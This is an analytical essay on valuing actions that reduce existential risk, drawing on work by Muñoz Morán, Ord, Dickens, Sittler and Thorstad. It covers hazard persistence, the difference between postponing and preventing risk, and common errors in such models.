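A small cut in cumulative hazard is worth the size of the cut times R(t), the expected value still to come. R(t) is an expectation formed today, so it already includes the chance that humanity never reaches t.

In the single-endpoint model, all the risk falls at t = 0 and R(0) is 0.80 v̄τ. Raising survival from 80 to 81 percent removes 0.0124 of cumulative hazard, so the formula gives a gain of 0.0099 v̄τ. Replacing ε with exp(ε) − 1 gives exactly 0.01 v̄τ, the earlier answer. The formula also works when the hazard changes over time. In the example from Muñoz Morán, halving the risk for five years removes 0.0056 of cumulative hazard from a future worth 5,117 years. The formula gives a gain of 28.7 years, and the full calculation gives 28.6.

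If the hazard is a constant h per year, R(0) is 1/h years. Cutting the hazard by a fraction f for a century then gains about 100fh × 1/h, or 100f years, as in the Simple Model.

For larger cuts, the value of the future rises by a proportion of exp(ε) − 1. Two projects that each remove 0.1 of cumulative hazard would each raise it by 10.5 percent alone and by 22.1 percent together, so the success of one makes the other slightly more valuable. If a catastrophe would leave something of value, such as a chance of recovery after a collapse, the modeller has to subtract that from the value of survival. If R(t) is negative, cutting the hazard does harm.

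As long as v is never negative, R(t) can't rise as t increases, because fewer years remain to be saved. How fast it falls depends on the long-run hazard. If a dangerous century is followed by safety until year 1,000,000, removing 0.01 of hazard in year 90 is worth 99.99 percent as much as removing it now. If the danger continues at 20 percent per century, the reduction in year 90 is worth 82 percent as much as an immediate one.

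### Start, size, persistence and later effects

Most actions change the hazard over a period of years. To value one, a modeller needs to know when its effect starts, how large it is, how long it persists and whether the action raises risk later. The gain is approximately the sum of each year's cut in the hazard multiplied by R for that year. The table gives the gain from four actions in years of the present world, assuming a hazard of 0.00223 a year for the first century.

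| Action | Safe from year 100 to year 1,000,000 | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the hazard by a tenth for 50 years, starting now | 9,000 | 4.8 |
| Does the same, starting in year 80 | 3,600 | 4.0 |
| Cuts the hazard by a tenth for ever | 18,000 | 50 |
| Cuts the hazard by a tenth for 50 years, then raises it by the same amount for 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If humanity is safe after year 100, the 50-year action that starts in year 80 has no hazard to reduce in its final 30 years. A permanent effect is then worth only twice as much as one lasting 50 years, compared with ten times as much if the danger never ends. The last action doesn't change the chance of surviving to year 100, so it is worth only half a year in both cases.

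Few effects stop on a particular date. Ord suggests multiplying a temporary effect by a decay curve that starts at 1 and falls over time. A simpler option is to assume the effect lasts at full strength for a fixed period and then ends, which Ord thinks may give most of the benefit with a single number. For example, a cut that fades with a half-life of 20 years removes as much total hazard as a full-strength cut lasting 29 years, provided the danger lasts long enough.

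The modeller also has to ask what would have happened without the action. Muñoz Morán describes an action in year 1 that lowers risk for ten years, but that somebody else would otherwise have taken in year 5. He leaves open how to measure its persistence. The value of acting early depends only on the difference between the hazard curves with and without the early action. If the later action would also have lasted ten years, and nobody renews either one, acting early adds protection from year 1 to year 5 and loses it from year 11 to year 15. If the hazard is the same in both periods, acting early only delays some of the risk by ten years.

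### Prevention and postponement

Suppose an action removes 0.01 of cumulative hazard now, with 800,000 expected years ahead. If that hazard never returns, the gain is 0.01 × 800,000, or 8,000 years. If it returns ten years later, the gain is

0.01 × (R(0) − R(10))

R(0) and R(10) differ by the expected value of the ten years between them, which is about ten years. Postponing the hazard therefore gains about 0.1 years, and preventing it is worth 80,000 times as much.

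Many measures both delay risk and permanently remove some of it. A ten-year ban on a dangerous kind of experiment, for example, might give people time to develop a defence. If that defence permanently removes 5 percent of the hazard, the removal is worth 400 years, while the delay itself is still worth about 0.1 years. Almost all of the ban's value therefore depends on what people do with the extra time.

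The hazard could also be larger when it returns. With 800,000 expected years ahead, the postponement loses 80 years overall if the 0.01 hazard returns 1 percent larger. An increase of only 1 part in 80,000 would cancel the benefit of a ten-year delay. If the danger continues at 20 percent per century, only 448 expected years lie ahead, and the hazard would have to return about 2.3 percent larger to cancel the benefit.

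Postponement looks much better to someone who counts only people now alive. If they have 40 years left on average, preventing the hazard gains each of them about 0.4 years, and postponing it by a decade gains about 0.09, more than a fifth as much. Two people can therefore agree on exactly how a measure changes the hazard but disagree on whether a delay is worth pursuing.

### Rethink Priorities' models

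Muñoz Morán built the model in the 2023 technical report partly to find out how much persistence matters. It extends the Simple Model by using years instead of centuries, letting risk and value change over time, and letting an action's effect last for any number of years. It keeps two of the original assumptions: extinction leaves nothing of value, and an action cuts risk by a fraction of its current level. Under the second assumption, each further percentage point is harder to remove when little risk is left.

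The report compares four risk profiles: constant risk, a time of perils, exponential decay towards a minimum, and two "great filters", which are dangerous periods that each lead to a safer one. Muñoz Morán combines these with five paths for the value of each year, and considers effects lasting 1, 5, 50, 500 and 2,000 years. The table gives some of the results for an action that cuts risk by 0.01 percent of its level, with value measured in years of the present world.

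| Risk profile | Effect lasts 5 years | 50 years | 2,000 years | 5 years, value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 55,000 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 44,000 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The largest differences come from growth in value. In the time of perils, cubic growth makes the same five-year action about 6 million times as valuable. Adding a second filter lowers the value of a short-lived action by about 18 percent, because humanity has another danger to survive, but it raises the value of an action that lasts 2,000 years, because that action is still in effect when the second filter arrives.

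Muñoz Morán emphasises that making an effect last longer adds the most value when the effect is short-lived. With constant risk, however, the returns diminish slowly, and an effect lasting 500 years is worth about 300 times as much as one lasting one year. In the time of perils, extending an effect from 50 years to 2,000 multiplies its value by only about 3.5, since most of the danger ends early.

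The report suggests that persistence is unlikely to exceed 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken an action's effects and somebody else would often have done something similar. The report offers no data for this hypothesis. Its examples range from a law on AI computing power that the next government repeals after five years to an asteroid shield that works for thousands of years. A friendly AI or self-sustaining settlements on other planets might also reduce risk for a very long time, but a single project would probably contribute only a little to either.

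A more serious problem is the lowest level of risk. In the default time-of-perils profile, the hazard falls to 0.0001 a year and stays there for ever. A reader objected that this makes a long future practically impossible. The chance of surviving another million years is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and a civilisation that had survived two million years would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in the next year. This minimum limits the expected length of the safe period to 10,000 years, even though it allows a 99 percent chance of surviving each century.

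This cap matters most when value grows. Dividing the minimum hazard by ten makes a cut in present risk about ten times as valuable if every year is equally good, and about 10,000 times as valuable if value grows with the cube of time. The value of the future is also finite in all 20 scenarios, even if the universe lasts for ever, because with a positive minimum hazard the probability of survival eventually falls faster than value grows on any of the five paths. Muñoz Morán notes that the proof fails if risk decays to zero, which is what many people who expect a time of perils have in mind.

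Rethink Priorities also released a tool in 2023 for comparing work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. In the tool, a project changes existential risk for a few decades and may increase it. By default, the tool counts only the next 1,000 years, but users can extend this. Each run draws 150,000 sets of inputs from probability distributions. Even with this many draws, the average result can switch between positive and negative from one run to the next when users allow a long future, and it stabilises only after billions of draws. The results depend mainly on when humanity's descendants go extinct and how fast they spread through space.

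The tool draws each input independently, which can give the expected value the wrong sign. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of removing 0.002 of cumulative hazard and a 10 percent chance of adding 0.002. The expected future has a 90 percent chance of being 1,000 years long and a 10 percent chance of being a million years long. If the project's effect is independent of the future's length, the project gains about 161 years on average. If it backfires exactly when the future would be long, it loses about 198 years on average. Rethink Priorities warns that a link between backfiring and fast expansion into space could make the expected value of this work massively negative.

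The model's developers also concede that some measures, such as a pause, increase risk later, and that the model doesn't account for this. This matters because slowing development can raise or lower the total risk, depending on what drives the hazard. Muñoz Morán's equations can accept any new risk profile, so a user could add a later rise, but the published results all assume that risk returns to its previous path when the action's effect ends.

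### Whether to reduce risk early or late

Persistence is also central to a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, Dickens (2020) argued that reducing risk in later centuries may matter more than reducing it now, because a cut is worth more when risk is already low. If the risk is 50 percent per century, humanity lasts two centuries on average. Halving the risk to 25 percent adds two centuries to that average, and halving it again adds four more. Dickens called the thesis "unlikely" and gave a 1 in 3 chance that extra work on long-term risk is more cost-effective than work on short-term risk.

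The arithmetic is correct, but it halves the risk in every century at once, so it compares two permanent cuts rather than an early cut and a late one. Dickens relied on Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), in which an early cut is worth more when later risk is lower. If the risk in every later century is r, removing one percentage point of risk from this century adds 0.01/r expected centuries. This gain is larger when r is lower because there is a longer future to save.

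Another of Sittler's examples makes the comparison clearer. Risk is 10 percent per century for ten centuries and 0.1 percent after that.

| Action | Gain in centuries |
|---|---|
| Halve the risk in this century only | 20 |
| Halve the risk in the 11th century only | 0.17 |
| Halve the risk in every century from the 11th onward | 350 |

Halving the risk for one century is worth over a hundred times as much now as in the model's 11th century, mainly because the risk now is a hundred times as high. Permanently cutting the later risk can be worth far more than either, since a cut of only about 5 percent would match halving the risk this century. Dickens's case is therefore strongest on persistence. Dickens thinks most current efforts, such as disarmament treaties, will fade within decades, and proposes building institutions that keep reducing risk far into the future.

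According to Sittler, Ord thinks some work could have such lasting effects because methods of arms control developed for nuclear weapons might help with later dangers, and stable institutions could deal with new risks as they arise. But an institution would have to keep working for a thousand years before it added any of the 350 centuries in the table, and neither Dickens nor Sittler offers evidence that one could.

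How long an effect lasts also depends on where the danger comes from. If a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, produce most of the risk, solving them could make humanity safe for good. Sittler contrasts this with Bostrom's image of an urn from which humanity keeps drawing new technologies, some of them deadly. If humanity has to survive 500 dangerous technologies, each with an independent 1 percent risk, its chance of survival is about 0.7 percent. Solving one of these dangers would do little about the rest, while an institution that reduced the risk from every new technology could be very valuable.

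Carl Shulman objected, as Thorstad's critics did, that assuming a constant high risk implies absurd certainty about the future. He preferred to start from Ord's estimates of a 1 in 6 risk this century and about 1 in 6 over all later history. On those estimates, the later danger makes preventing a catastrophe this century only a sixth to a third less valuable than preventing one afterwards. Measured from today, the gap is smaller still, because removing 0.01 of cumulative hazard in either period improves the chance of surviving both by the same factor. The two cuts are therefore worth about the same if most of the value comes after both dangers.

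Dickens accepted that early work is almost certainly better on Ord's numbers, but replied with a case where the risk is 10 percent this century and 90 percent over all later centuries. The cumulative hazards are 0.105 and 2.30. If one reform could affect all of the later hazard, removing 1 percent of it would be worth up to 22 times as much as removing 1 percent of this century's. Dickens didn't think these conditions likely. Another reader pointed out that the claim about low risk applies to the risk per century. When the total risk over all time is low, halving it gains less because there is less to remove.

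A separate argument for waiting is that money can grow. With a constant hazard of 0.00223 a year, cutting the risk by a given fraction for a year loses only 0.22 percent of its value for every year of delay. Investing at any higher real return and spending later would then do more good, provided that each dollar still buys the same fractional cut. In a time of perils, money saved until the danger has passed can reduce almost no risk, and a catastrophe before then destroys the savings as well. The case for early work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also challenges the assumption that each dollar will buy the same fractional cut later, since a dollar removes less risk when more people are already working on it.

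### Checking a finished model

The first inputs to vary are the long-run hazard and how long the action's effect lasts. The table shows the value of an action that cuts the hazard by a tenth, starting now, as these two inputs change. The hazard is 0.00223 a year for the first century, and the future ends at year 1,000,000 if nothing ends it sooner. Values are again in years of the present world.

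| Hazard per year after year 100 | Effect lasts 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00223 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 90 | 210 |
| 0.000001 | 560 | 5,700 | 11,000 |
| 0 | 890 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

The value changes by a factor of roughly 600 to 1,900 with the long-run hazard, and by a factor of 20 to 60 with the persistence. If the decision is the same in every cell, the modeller can end the analysis there. If it changes between the second and third rows, the modeller probably can't settle it by better estimating this century's risk.

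The modeller should report the result for each structure before averaging. With the earlier odds of 10 percent for complete safety after year 100 and 90 percent for continuing danger, the 50-year action is worth about 904 years on average. A reader who sees only that average can't tell that more than 99 percent of it comes from the possibility of complete safety. Fitted structures can disagree by more than the uncertainty within any one of them, so the separate results are often more informative than the average.

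Every probability also needs a stated period that it covers. Sittler describes a common shortcut that multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by 1 − R, where R is the total risk of failing to reach it. Anyone who uses only this century's risk for R assumes that all later centuries are safe.

The last check is for errors that bias the estimate in a known direction. Thorstad identifies three that make reducing risk look more valuable than it is: confusing the risk in one period with cumulative risk, ignoring background risk, and neglecting how population changes over time. The table lists others, on the assumption that the expected value still to come is positive.

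| Error | Effect on the estimated value of the action |
|---|---|
| Treating a cut in this century's risk as an equal cut in the risk over all time | Too high |
| Leaving out risk after the dangerous period | Too high |
| Assuming a larger future population than is likely | Too high |
| Counting postponed danger as prevented | Too high |
| Overestimating persistence while danger remains | Too high |
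| Ignoring what others would have done anyway | Usually too high |
| Leaving out a later rise in risk that the action causes | Too high |
| Fixing the long-run hazard at a level that may be far too high | Too low |
| Averaging possible long-run hazards before calculating the value | Too low |
| Stopping the calculation while good years remain | Too low |
| Giving the world after a catastrophe a value of zero | Too high if that world would be good, too low if it would be bad |
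| Treating related inputs as independent | Either direction |
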